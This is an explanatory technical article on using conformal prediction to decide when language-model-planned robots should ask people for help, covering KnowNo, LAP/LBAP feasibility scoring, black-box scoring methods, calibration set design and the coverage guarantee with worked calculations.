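# Conformal prediction for deciding when robots planned by language models should ask for help

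## Why a robot needs a rule for asking

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a model's unreliable confidence into a set of possible answers that contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses. Since 2023, roboticists have used it to decide whether a robot should act on an instruction or first ask the person what they meant. These robots get their plans from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

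In the standard example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds two bowls, one metal and one plastic. The person means the plastic one but has not said so. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show the danger of a confident guess, since the metal bowl could damage the microwave or even start a fire. Asking would avoid that risk, but a robot that asks "which bowl?" when there is only one is a nuisance. *How do you make a robot smarter?* (Princeton Engineering, 2024) draws the same contrast between a table with one bowl and a table with five. The robot therefore needs a rule for telling these situations apart, and the rule has to work for instructions that nobody foresaw.

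Ren and colleagues define a *scenario* as the combination of an environment, an instruction and the goal the person had in mind. The robot observes the environment and receives the instruction, but it can only infer the goal.

### The planner, the camera and the arm

In most of the systems discussed here, the language model only reads and writes text, while other modules handle perception and movement. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described the robot as the language model's "hands and eyes". Their system, SayCan, had a library of short skills, each with a description such as "pick up the can". At every step, the language model estimated how likely each description was as the next step in carrying out the instruction. A separately trained function estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current position, so "pick up the apple" scored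 low in an empty corridor. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, added its description to the text and repeated the process until "done" scored highest.

In Ren and colleagues' robots, an object detector finds the things on the counter, and the language model receives them as a sentence, such as "On the counter there is a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi." The model proposes an action in words, and another module converts the words into a movement of the arm. *Planner* here means only the language model. The distinction matters because the planner can choose an action that suits the description it receives even when the detector has made that description wrong.

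### Two reasons to ask

A planner may have reason to ask a question because the instruction is ambiguous or because the model does not know something that a competent person would. *Introspective Planning*, a paper on refining planners' uncertainty, distinguishes ambiguity, a property of the language people use, from hallucination, a defect in which the model confidently produces false output.

In the kitchen tests of Ren and colleagues, the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer" is ambiguous because there are two drawers, and more knowledge about kitchens wouldn't help the planner work out which one the person means. "I want a healthy fruit to munch on" has one right answer in the test, the apple, so any uncertainty about it comes from the planner's own limitations.

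The microwave example involves both kinds of uncertainty. The instruction could refer to either bowl, but anyone who knows what metal does in a microwave can rule one out. A better-informed planner might take the plastic bowl without asking, and would presumably be right. Better models should therefore make some of a robot's questions unnecessary, but they will not help with the drawers unless they learn the speaker's habits.

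### What robots did before 2023

Ahn and colleagues allowed that instructions to SayCan could be "long, abstract, or ambiguous", but SayCan never asked for help. It always carried out the top-scoring skill, even if the runner-up had almost the same score.

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) used detectors to tell the planner in words which objects were present and whether the last action had worked, so that it could revise its plan. Over 120 runs with a kitchen robot, some of which the experimenters deliberately disturbed, this feedback raised the success rate from 30.8 percent for SayCan to 60.4 percent. The gain comes from noticing that a step has failed, so the feedback doesn't help when the robot successfully carries out the wrong step, such as putting the wrong bowl in the microwave.

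*Inner Monologue* also let the planner ask a person a question, in a case study alongside the main trials. The behaviour came from a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Ren and colleagues object that such prompts need careful tuning to keep the robot from relying on people too much. They also object that a prompt offers no way to set in advance how often the robot will succeed, which seems to me true however well the prompt is tuned.

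Asking whenever the model's own confidence drops below some level, say 80 percent, is an unreliable alternative, because a model that is 80 percent confident need not be right 80 percent of the time. Language models produce plausible falsehoods with high confidence, and *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) still describes planners as often overconfident and wrong, especially over long tasks. Ren and colleagues tried a more careful version, which adds up the confidence of the most likely actions until the sum passes the user's target success rate, but it did not reach that rate consistently.

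This problem may persist in newer models. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Stated confidence differs from a model's internal probabilities, and these agents were not physical robots, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, it is a reason to check a confidence score against past cases before relying on it.

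### Conformal prediction in words

Conformal prediction is a way of doing that check. Suppose a commuter guesses every morning how long her drive to work will take, and afterwards notes how many minutes the guess was off. After 99 drives, she sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the ninetieth is 12 minutes. The next morning she guesses as usual and allows 12 minutes either way. The true driving time has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within that range.

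If the new day is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in a ranking of all hundred errors, and in ninety of those places it is no larger than the cut-off. This is true even if the commuter guesses badly. A hopeless guesser would have a cut-off of 40 minutes and a range too wide to be useful, but the range would contain the true value just as often.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with essentially this procedure. Being "like the others" requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, so someone who saw the hundred errors shuffled could not pick out the new one. If roadworks start on the hundredth morning, this condition fails and the 90 percent guarantee no longer holds.

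For a robot, the answer is an action from a short list instead of a number of minutes. The past cases are scenarios for which a person has recorded the correct action. They form the *calibration set*, which is kept separate from the scenarios used for testing. For each past case, the software looks up the planner's confidence in the correct action. It then sets a threshold low enough that the correct action reached it in the desired share of cases, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set. In a new scenario, every candidate action that reaches the threshold goes into the *prediction set*. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios in which that set contains the correct action. It is an average over the scenarios the robot meets, so it doesn't guarantee the same share among those involving microwaves.

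Conformal prediction can give a valid guarantee even with a bad model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that if the scores are random noise, the method returns a random selection of the possible answers, which is useless but large enough to include the right one at the guaranteed rate. Similarly, a robot with a poor planner would keep its guaranteed success rate by asking for help all the time. Ren and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they swapped in a weaker model.

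### KnowNo

Ren and colleagues built a system on this idea called KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know". It is meant to let a robot succeed at a rate the user specifies, with as little human help as possible. Either aim is easy to meet alone, because a robot can avoid most wrong choices by checking every move with an owner who always answers truthfully, and it can minimize human help by never asking. Letting the user set the rate makes sense because some mistakes do more harm than others. Princeton Engineering gives the example of a surgical robot, which should have a much lower tolerance for error than a robot tidying a living room.

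The success rate holds however inaccurate the model's confidence is, provided that the calibration cases resemble the new ones, the person answers truthfully and the robot can carry out the chosen action. But the claim that the robot asks for the least help also requires the model's confidence to match the true probabilities, which planners tend to get wrong. "Help" here means the average number of options that the robot presents to the person. Someone who has to answer ten short questions in an evening may care more about the number of interruptions, a measure that Ren and colleagues leave to future work.

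In KnowNo, the language model generates several candidate actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then forms the prediction set from the candidates that reach the threshold. If the set holds exactly one action, the robot goes ahead; otherwise it asks the person to choose. A low-level module then turns the chosen action into movement. In the example of the two bowls on the counter, the robot asks "which bowl?" if the planner gives both enough confidence, but picks up the plastic bowl without asking if the planner strongly favours it.

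Fourteen people at Princeton University and Google DeepMind developed KnowNo. Ren and colleagues presented it in a talk at the 7th Conference on Robot Learning in 2023 and published it in the proceedings. The lead author, Allen Ren, won the conference's Best Student Paper Award, according to NVIDIA's profile page *Allen Ren*. Roboticists had already used conformal prediction to detect faults and to predict the paths of moving obstacles, but Ren and colleagues knew of no earlier work that applied it to planning with language.

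### Use in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since built on the rule. Wang and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, leave it unchanged but retrain the planner so that fewer sets contain more than one action. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) object that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any action it chooses. Their system, from Carnegie Mellon University, includes "none of the above" among the candidates. The robot asks what the person meant if the set has several entries, and asks the person to step in and correct its movements if the set contains only "none of the above".

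Other researchers use prediction sets for related problems. *CPNav* (2026) builds sets of navigation actions for a robot searching for an object in an unfamiliar place, and *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that follow directions given in words. *DROM* (2026) sorts requests to a robot into clear, ambiguous and out of scope, and treats an empty set as a sign that the request matches none of the robot's skills. It wrongly classed 20 percent of the requests for tasks that needed several skills as clear, because their sets contained only one skill.

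The method that differs most is for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands and so provide no list of sentences from which to form a set. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a predictor of how far each action will stray from an expert's, and the robot asks for an expert's action when the predicted error is too high. To find the cut-off, they run whole tasks at many candidate values, count the failures, and keep the values that pass a statistical test against the user's chosen failure rate. This is risk control, which is related to conformal prediction. Average success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a system that never asks, though some of this gain is expected because an expert supplied the actions at the hard moments. The robot met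 its target in most settings, but not all.

All of this is research, and it is hard to tell whether any robot on sale uses such a rule. The wider field is also young. Lin and colleagues found, in the 120 papers at the core of their survey, almost no work on the uncertainty of language-model agents before 2024, many papers in 2025, and rapid growth into 2026.

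## Turning a plan into scored options

A language model can phrase a robot's next action in many different ways, but conformal prediction needs a short list of options, each with a score. KnowNo therefore calls the model twice, first to generate the options and then to score them.

### From an instruction to five letters

In their kitchen tests, Ren and colleagues begin the first prompt by telling the model that it is a robot facing a counter with two closed drawers (top and middle) and bins for landfill, recycling and compost. Four worked examples follow. Each gives the objects on the counter, a request such as "Put that drink in the top drawer", and four possible next actions labelled A to D. The prompt ends with the new scene and request, and the model continues the pattern by writing four actions of its own. The examples are meant to show the model that the four actions should differ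 in meaning, not just in wording.

The software then adds a fifth action, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and relabels them A to E. It prompts the model again with the scene, the request and the new list, and instructs it to answer with a single letter. Before answering, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software takes the probabilities of the five letters, rather than the answer itself, and rescales them to add up to one. These are the confidence scores.

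For the ambiguous request to put the Coke in the drawer, Ren and colleagues list five options, which are to pick up the Coke, to pick it up and put it in the top drawer, to pick it up and put it in the bottom drawer, to pick up the Pepsi, and "an option not listed here". The first option overlaps with both drawer options because picking up the Coke is their first step. The third refers to a bottom drawer, although the prompt mentioned only a top and a middle one. A person would see what the planner meant, but each option has its own letter and is treated as a separate answer.

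The multiple-choice format still has several advantages. It reduces choosing a plan to predicting one token, which is what language models are trained to do, and their training text includes many multiple-choice questions. It also starts by discarding the many actions to which the model gives a low probability.

### Why the sentence itself makes a poor score

A more obvious approach would skip the letters and ask how probable the model finds each action as a sentence. For a sentence y made of tokens σ₁ to σₖ, that probability is a product:

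p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

A sentence's score is the product of its token probabilities, none of which can exceed one, so adding a token almost always lowers the score. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token sentence scores 0.59 and a ten-token sentence 0.35, even though the model is equally sure of each token in both.

A separate problem is that a planner can word the same action in different ways, such as by mentioning opening the drawer before or after the sponge. Each wording gets its own probability, and neither probability measures how sure the model is about the action. Earlier researchers handled this by sampling many answers and grouping the ones that meant the same thing. Asking the model for four different actions at the start achieves much the same result with less computation.

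Ren and colleagues tested the letters against two sentence scores on a simulated table with three blocks and three bowls. The instructions were vague in one of three ways. Some used an odd name for a thing, such as "receptacle" for a bowl (attribute ambiguity). Others said "next to" when the person had a particular side in mind (spatial), or "a few" when the person meant an exact number (numeric). One sentence score was the raw product above. The other was perplexity, which averages over the tokens to cancel the effect of length, and which is low when the sentence is likely:

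perplexity(y) = exp( −(1/k) × Σ log p(σᵢ | σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁) )

Conformal prediction set the threshold for all three scores, with a target success rate of 85 percent. A worse scoring method should therefore make the robot ask for help more often rather than make more mistakes. The table gives the help rate, with the average number of options in the prediction set in brackets.

| Ambiguity | Letters | Raw sentence probability | Perplexity |
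|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 18% (1.18) | 32% (1.33) | 36% (1.35) |
| Spatial | 69% (2.23) | 82% (2.50) | 88% (2.67) |
| Numeric | 79% (2.17) | 100% (4.06) | 100% (4.06) |

With sentence scores, the robot asked for help on every instruction with numeric ambiguity and offered the person about four of the five options. Differences in option length are a likely cause. When the instruction mentioned "a handful of receptacles", the list included moving two bowls and moving three bowls, and naming three takes more words. Option lengths varied far more in the numeric lists than in the other two kinds, and the sets also grew most in the numeric lists.

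But length can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity corrects for it and did no better than the raw product. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice question also makes the model's confidence more accurate. One plausible reason is that the model sees all five options together when it picks a letter, whereas a sentence score is computed for each action without showing the model the others. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

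### Multiplying by feasibility

A letter's probability reflects how well an action seems to fit the request, and the planner can give a high probability to something the robot cannot or should not do. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, keep KnowNo's letters but multiply each one by a feasibility score between 0 and 1:

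p(yⁱ) = p\*(yⁱ) × aⁱ

LAP multiplies p\*(yⁱ), the letter probability of option i, by aⁱ, the option's feasibility. The option enters the prediction set if the product p(yⁱ) is greater than a threshold t. SayCan had already multiplied a language score by an estimate of what the robot could do, but its estimate came from functions trained on robot data. LAP instead uses three checks that need no training.

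The context check looks only at names. The software picks out the objects mentioned in the action and compares them with the list of objects found in the scene:

a_c = 1 if every object in the action is on the list, and 0 otherwise

This removes actions on objects that aren't there. Planners are most likely to invent an object when the person's words suggest it, for example when someone asks for a "coffee cup" and the detector has reported no object by that name. Even KnowNo's prompt contains this mistake, in a sample list that includes "pick up the kettle chips" for a counter where the only chips are jalapeño and rice.

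The perception check allows for doubt about what the camera saw. A vision-language model searches the camera images s for each of the n objects named in the action, and the score is its average confidence that they are present:

a_perc = (1/n) × Σ p(oʲ | s)

If the model finds the named object in the same place as an object already on the list, the score drops to 0, because that usually means the planner has used two names for the same object.

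For the prompt check, the software queries the language model on whether the action is "possible and safe" in this scene, and uses the normalised probability of the answer "True" as the score a_pr. This requires an extra query for every option, but it's the only check that can account for danger.

Suppose the letter scores are 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.4 for the metal bowl, and the threshold is 0.2. Both bowls enter the set, so the robot asks for help. If the prompt check scores are 0.9 for the plastic bowl and 0.1 for the metal one, multiplying them by the letter scores gives 0.45 and 0.04. Only the plastic bowl then stays in the set, and the robot microwaves it without asking.

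Mullen and Manocha noticed an improvement with the prompt check on tasks with a safety component, but some of it may be due to a worked example in the feasibility prompt. The example puts a metal bowl in a microwave and gives the answer "False", and the kitchen tasks come from KnowNo, whose list includes the bowl and the microwave.

The context check can also exclude the right action. If the detector reports a "mug" and the planner writes "cup", that action may score exactly 0, and no positive threshold would then include it.

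### What LAP's curves measure

On the simulated table, with GPT-4 as the planner, the context check alone worked best. At a success rate of 60 percent, it cut the help rate from 30.1 percent with KnowNo's letters to 8.9 percent. On the kitchen tasks, multiplying the context and prompt checks worked best, cutting the help rate from 63 to 42 percent at a success rate of 70 percent. Mullen and Manocha had no robot with a suitable arm, so a wheeled TurtleBot drove to the chosen object and a person put it in a basket. The trial therefore mostly tested whether the planner chose well.

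Both experiments supplied the true list of objects, which favours the context check. In 20 further scenarios, the vision model LLaVA wrote the scene description instead, and four of its descriptions included objects that weren't there. The perception check helped screen these out. The sample is small, but a robot in a real kitchen also has to work without the true list.

The 60 and 70 percent figures come from curves of success rate against help rate, which Mullen and Manocha plotted by running each score at thresholds from 0.0000001 to 0.7. "KnowNo" in these plots means KnowNo's letter probabilities at each of those thresholds, without the conformal calibration that would normally choose one. The curves show which score better separates right actions from wrong ones. They do not test a guarantee, because nobody can tell which threshold yields 70 percent success without looking at the test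 answers. It would be more useful to calibrate a threshold for LAP's products in the usual way, which a developer could do because conformal prediction accepts any score.

The headline points also somewhat overstate LAP's advantage. Both are well below the 85 percent target that Ren and colleagues used for most of their tests, and the gap is smaller over the whole range of thresholds. The area under the curve, where higher is better, rose from 0.699 to 0.780 in simulation and from 0.67 to 0.72 in the kitchen. In simulation, asking GPT-4 to label its choice "certain" or "uncertain" came close to LAP at 77 percent success. But that label has no threshold to adjust, so a user who wanted 90 percent success could not request it.

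Help rates in the two papers are not directly comparable because the planners were prompted differently. In the simulated tests, KnowNo's prompt used different worked examples for each type of ambiguity, so the examples matched the kind of vagueness in each instruction. Mullen and Manocha learned this only when they wrote to KnowNo's developers. They used one prompt for all three types, reasoning that a robot can't know in advance how an instruction will be vague. Their version seems closer to real use.

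The method is now called LBAP. Mullen and Manocha's *LBAP* (2024) is the current version of the same paper, first posted in March 2024 and last revised in June 2025, and *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025) appeared in the proceedings of the robotics conference IROS in October 2025. The revised abstract drops the word "feasibility" and describes the method as Bayesian inference, which combines "scene grounding" (what is actually present) with "world knowledge" to correct the planner's confidence. Multiplying one probability by another piece of evidence is already close to Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief this way. The abstract also repeats the earlier main result, a reduction in help of over 33 percent at 70 percent success. Much of the change may therefore be in how the method is justified, with the arithmetic mostly unchanged.

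### When the letters mislead

Language models tend to score some letters higher than others, regardless of the options behind them. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual planner, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, it favored D and E over A and B. Shuffling the options randomizes which ones the bias affects but doesn't remove it. With five positions, the right action still lands on A or B two times in five, and its score is then too low. Calibration has to lower the threshold to include it, which also lets in wrong options. With GPT-3.5 the robot asked for help in 86 percent of the kitchen scenarios, against 67 percent with PaLM 2, at the same rate of correct plans. Averaging each option's score over several different orders should cancel much of the bias, but it requires more queries.

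Some biases concern the options themselves, and shuffling has no effect on these. In one published scenario, the counter holds a Sprite, a Coke and some chips, and the person says "Put the soda in the drawer." With two sodas and two drawers, the instruction has four reasonable readings. KnowNo's prediction set contained only one of them, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot went ahead without asking. That happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues count it as a success, as the method requires, but also see it as a sign that the model favours top drawers over middle ones. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

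Overlapping options cause another problem. If the model is 80 percent sure of an action but the list contains it twice in different words, each copy may get about 40 percent. Either both copies pass the threshold and the robot asks a pointless question, or both miss it and the right action is excluded. KnowNo relies on its worked examples to keep the options distinct, but this doesn't always work, as the list for the Coke and the drawer shows. LAP's perception check catches cases where the planner offers the same object under two names, but it doesn't catch two descriptions of the same movement.

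The right action can also be missing from the list, which is why the list includes "an option not listed here." If that option is in the prediction set and is correct, the person tells the robot what to do. The coverage guarantee still holds because the set contains a correct answer, but the robot has contributed very little. If the planner often leaves out the right action, the person will often have to do the planning.

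More capable models can also fail at this step. Mullen and Manocha found that GPT-4-Turbo often responded to the first prompt by asking for clarification instead of giving four options. That left nothing to score, which limited the success rate regardless of the threshold. Asking for clarification may well have been sensible, but the format allows questions only after scoring, so a model that asks earlier counts as having failed.

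If the option letter is read straight away, the model has to choose without first reasoning about the request. Introspective planning, a later refinement, has it write out that reasoning before it chooses.

### Scores for models that hide their probabilities

Everything so far requires access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has that access. If a model is available only through a company's interface, the company decides whether to provide the probabilities. The experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were possible because OpenAI did. A developer who wants the strongest commercial planner may find that its provider no longer supplies probabilities for the option letters. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls methods that need internal access "inapplicable to state-of-the-art models",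 which is too sweeping for models with open weights.

Some newer methods need more access to the language model than KnowNo does. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* feeds the model's internal features into small additional networks, which separately estimate how clear a task is and how familiar it is to the model. This method can't be used with closed models, because they don't expose those features.

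The simplest substitute is to count answers. Ren and colleagues asked the model the letter question 20 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt, and scored each option by how often the model chose it. This worked well at lower success rates, where the robot asked few questions. However, it took 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios the model never chose the right option in any of the 20 trials. A threshold cannot separate the right option from others that also score zero, so beyond a certain point more help did not raise the success rate. If anything, the comparison favored the counting method, because its prompts together included many more worked examples than KnowNo's fixed prompt.

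LofreeCP, which Su and colleagues published in 2024 for question answering, samples the model repeatedly and scores each answer by its frequency. It then adjusts the score for how scattered the answers are overall and how close each one is in meaning to the most common answer. A few dozen samples produce many tied frequencies, and the adjustments separate them. Conformal prediction then sets the threshold as usual. The method still cannot include an answer that never appears in the samples. The benchmark AmbiK has since compared LofreeCP with KnowNo and LAP on ambiguous kitchen instructions.

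A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which takes one query. Zhang and colleagues describe such statements as noisy and sensitive to the prompt's wording. They also object to repeated sampling because it is slow and the model can make the same mistake every time. Their more basic objection is that all these signals, including token probabilities, come from the same network that made the prediction and so share its blind spots.

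They get the score from outside the model instead. Their task is narrower than planning, since the robot only has to find the object in an image that matches a phrase. For each new request, the software searches labelled past cases for ones with similar words and images, then uses the model's record on those cases to estimate how likely the model is to be right. If it finds few similar cases, the uncertainty goes up. The prediction set contains every region of the image whose estimated probability reaches a threshold, and the robot checks these regions with the person.

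On one part of RefCOCO, a standard collection of photographs with phrases that identify objects, this raised a model called Molmo from 69.5 to 80.9 on a measure of how well the scores separate right regions from wrong ones. Sampling Molmo on five altered copies of each input did slightly better, at 82.5. Combining the two methods reached 88.3, so the outside record adds information that repeated sampling doesn't provide, though it doesn't replace sampling. Molmo and the other model tested, Qwen2.5-VL, both have public weights, so the results show the method working on open models treated as if they were closed.

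The guarantee also may not hold, because Zhang and colleagues describe both the estimates and the threshold as coming from the same set of labelled cases, and the standard proof needs different cases for each. A past case that helps produce its own score tends to look more predictable than a new one, so a threshold based on such cases may be too strict.

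## Collecting calibration scenarios and setting the threshold

A score of 0.25 for an option means little until a developer knows how correct actions have scored in the past. To find out, the developer collects labelled scenarios, which is most of the work, and then does a short calculation.

### What goes into the calibration set

The calibration scenarios should arise in the same way as those the robot will meet in use. Ren and colleagues ask for scenarios that are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they all come from the same probability distribution and none influences another. The developer needs a way to sample from that distribution but doesn't need a formula for it.

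Ren and colleagues built their own source of scenarios for their experiments. For the simulated table, they took a goal from a template, such as "put two blocks in the blue bowl", and paired it with an instruction that expressed it more or less vaguely. For the kitchen, they listed 18 objects, put three on the counter at a time, and drew equally from seven types of instruction. These ranged from "Bring me a Coke" to requests with an unsafe reading, such as putting a bowl on the stove. When an instruction was ambiguous, they picked the intended goal at random, so "Put the Coke in the drawer" meant the top drawer about half the time.

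The planner then writes its options for each scenario, and a person marks the one that matches the goal. If none does, the correct label is "an option not listed here". Labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones, which need a label for every step because calibration covers whole sequences. The labels refer to the planner's own options, so a developer has to label again after changing the model or prompt that writes them, but not after changing only how they are scored.

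These hours don't include finding realistic scenarios. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that collects them in its owner's home, while the owner explains what each request meant. At ten requests a day, collecting 400 scenarios would take 40 days.

The mix of calibration scenarios matters as well as the number. Suppose a planner always gives the top drawer 0.9 and the middle drawer 0.1, while people want each drawer equally often. If 40 percent of the scenarios are of this kind, the correct action scores only 0.1 in 20 percent of all scenarios. With a target success rate of 85 percent, the threshold then has to drop to 0.1, and the robot asks which drawer the person means. If only 20 percent of the scenarios are of this kind, the correct action scores 0.1 in 10 percent of all scenarios, which is within the 15 percent of errors that the user allows. As long as few other scenarios have low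 scores, the threshold stays above 0.1, and the robot always uses the top drawer without asking. Adding extra hard cases to be safe therefore makes the robot ask more. If a developer collects mostly easy cases, the robot will act too readily once it meets harder ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover this kind of distribution shift.

### From scores to a threshold

For each calibration scenario, the software computes a nonconformity score, which is one minus the planner's confidence in the correct action:

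sᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the text that the planner reads in scenario i, including the options, yᵢ is the correct action, and f is the confidence score. The nonconformity score is high when the planner is wrong or unsure. When a request has several correct actions, Ren and colleagues use the one with the highest confidence, such as a Coke or a Pepsi for a person who asks for a cola and would accept either.

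The software sorts the N scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at rank k:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and 1 − ε is the target success rate. The score at that rank is called q̂. In a new scenario x, the prediction set contains every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂:

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

With a calibration set of 19 scenarios and a target of 90 percent, ε = 0.1 and k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.82, the threshold is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Suppose the robot's five options in a new scene have confidence 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. Two of them reach 0.18, so the prediction set has two entries and the robot asks for help. If the top two options had confidence 0.80 and 0.10, only one would reach the threshold and the robot would act.

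The threshold of 0.18 admits the correct action in 18 of the 19 calibration scenarios, or 94.7 percent, although the target is only 90. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the excess as a correction for noise. The calibration scenarios give only an estimate of how often a threshold will admit the correct action in future, and a threshold picked to match the target exactly on those scenarios would tend to fall slightly short on new ones. The correction shrinks quickly as the number of calibration scenarios grows. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85 percent, it means taking the 341st score instead of the 340th.

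With very few scenarios, k can be larger than the number of scores, so no kth score exists. For example, eight scenarios and a target of 90 percent give k = 9. The method then admits all the options, and the robot asks for help every time. With a target of 99 percent, the robot can't act alone unless there are at least 99 scenarios.

### Why the set contains the right action often enough

The proof is a few lines long. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives it for a system that warns when a drone is about to fly unsafely, and the same steps work for planners.

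Let sₙ₊₁ be the nonconformity score of the correct action in the new scenario, with n standing for the number of calibration scenarios N. The robot cannot compute this score, because it doesn't know which action is correct, but the score has some definite value. The correct action is in the prediction set exactly when its confidence is at least 1 − q̂, which is the same as sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all N + 1 scores. If the scenarios are exchangeable and no two scores are tied, the new score, like the commuter's new error, is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. Therefore

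P(correct action in the set) = k / (N + 1) = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (N + 1)

Rounding up can only increase the result, and it adds less than 1 to the numerator, so

1 − ε ≤ P(correct action in the set) ≤ 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1)

In the example with 19 scenarios, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90 percent. With 400 scenarios, it can exceed the target by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

The upper bound shows that the method's coverage isn't far above the level it guarantees. But the bound limits only coverage, so the prediction sets can still be large.

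If scores can be tied, the lower bound still holds but the upper one may not. Ties are rare with letter probabilities, but common when a developer scores each option by how often it appears in 20 sampled answers, because the count can take only 21 values. The robot may then ask more often than the target requires. Breaking the ties at random would fix this, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that people usually don't bother.

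The proof also requires the developer to fix the scoring method before calibration. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone chooses whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set, then uses the same set to compute the threshold. The guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model may have done better partly by luck on those cases. A developer who tries several prompts should likewise compare them on other scenarios and not use the calibration set until the prompt is final.

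### One calibration set, many scenarios

The probability in the proof averages over the random draw of both the new scenario and the calibration set. In practice, a developer collects one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold for months. If those 400 scenarios happened to be unusually easy, the threshold is too strict, and the robot will miss its target for as long as it uses that threshold.

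The average guarantee still holds for each new scenario when the calibration set is reused, in the sense that the probability of success, judged before anyone collects the set, is at least 1 − ε. Ren and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that the guarantee would need a fresh set for every new scenario. But the guarantee doesn't cover a particular robot's long-run success rate, because all of that robot's scenarios share one threshold, which depends on the calibration scenarios that happened to be collected.

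Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much this luck matters. Suppose the scenarios are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties. The coverage of one fixed threshold, measured over an endless supply of new scenarios, then follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(k, N + 1 − k)

The Beta distribution of coverage has mean k/(N + 1), the same number as in the proof. With 400 scenarios and k = 341, the mean is just over 85 percent, but nearly half of all possible calibration sets give coverage below 85 percent, and about one in a hundred gives 81 percent or less. With 50 scenarios, one in a hundred gives about 73 percent or less. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same distribution and notes that a finite test set adds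 more randomness, so a measured success rate varies more than the Beta distribution predicts.

One remedy is to collect more data. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which for a target of 90 percent typically gives a coverage between 88 and 92 percent. The alternative is to aim higher than the target. Ren and colleagues calibrate with a smaller error rate, ε̂, chosen so that the coverage reaches the user's real target for 99 percent of possible calibration sets:

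coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The right-hand side is the level that the coverage falls below with probability δ, which Ren and colleagues set to 0.01. For 400 scenarios and a target of 85 percent, the largest v that works is 44. This makes ε̂ about 0.11, so the developer has to calibrate for 89 percent coverage. The threshold then comes from the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

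A counting argument close to Vovk's own proof gives the same answer. Let t be the score that 85 percent of correct actions fall below. The robot's coverage is less than 85 percent only if q̂ is below t, which requires at least 357 of the 400 calibration scores to be below t. Each score is below t with probability 0.85, so the expected number is 340, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance of 357 or more is just under 1 percent, and the chance of 356 or more is just over 1 percent.

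The same calculation for smaller sets shows how the margin grows. All rows use a target of 85 percent.

| Calibration scenarios | Rank for the average guarantee | Rank for 99% certainty | Average coverage at the stricter rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44th | 49th | 96% |
| 100 | 86th | 94th | 93% |
| 400 | 341st | 357th | 89% |

With 50 scenarios, the developer has to use the second-largest score, so one unusual scenario can change the threshold a lot. With fewer than 29 scenarios, even the largest score isn't enough for 99 percent certainty, and the robot has to ask every time.

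Spending less time on labelling therefore means the robot asks more questions. At the pace Ren and colleagues report, 50 single-step scenarios would take about 11 minutes to label instead of an hour and a half. But the robot would then ask questions as if its user wanted 96 percent success, for as long as it kept that threshold. The extra labelling seems well worth it for a robot in daily use. Going from 400 scenarios to 1,000 would help less, since the developer would still need to calibrate at roughly 87.5 percent.

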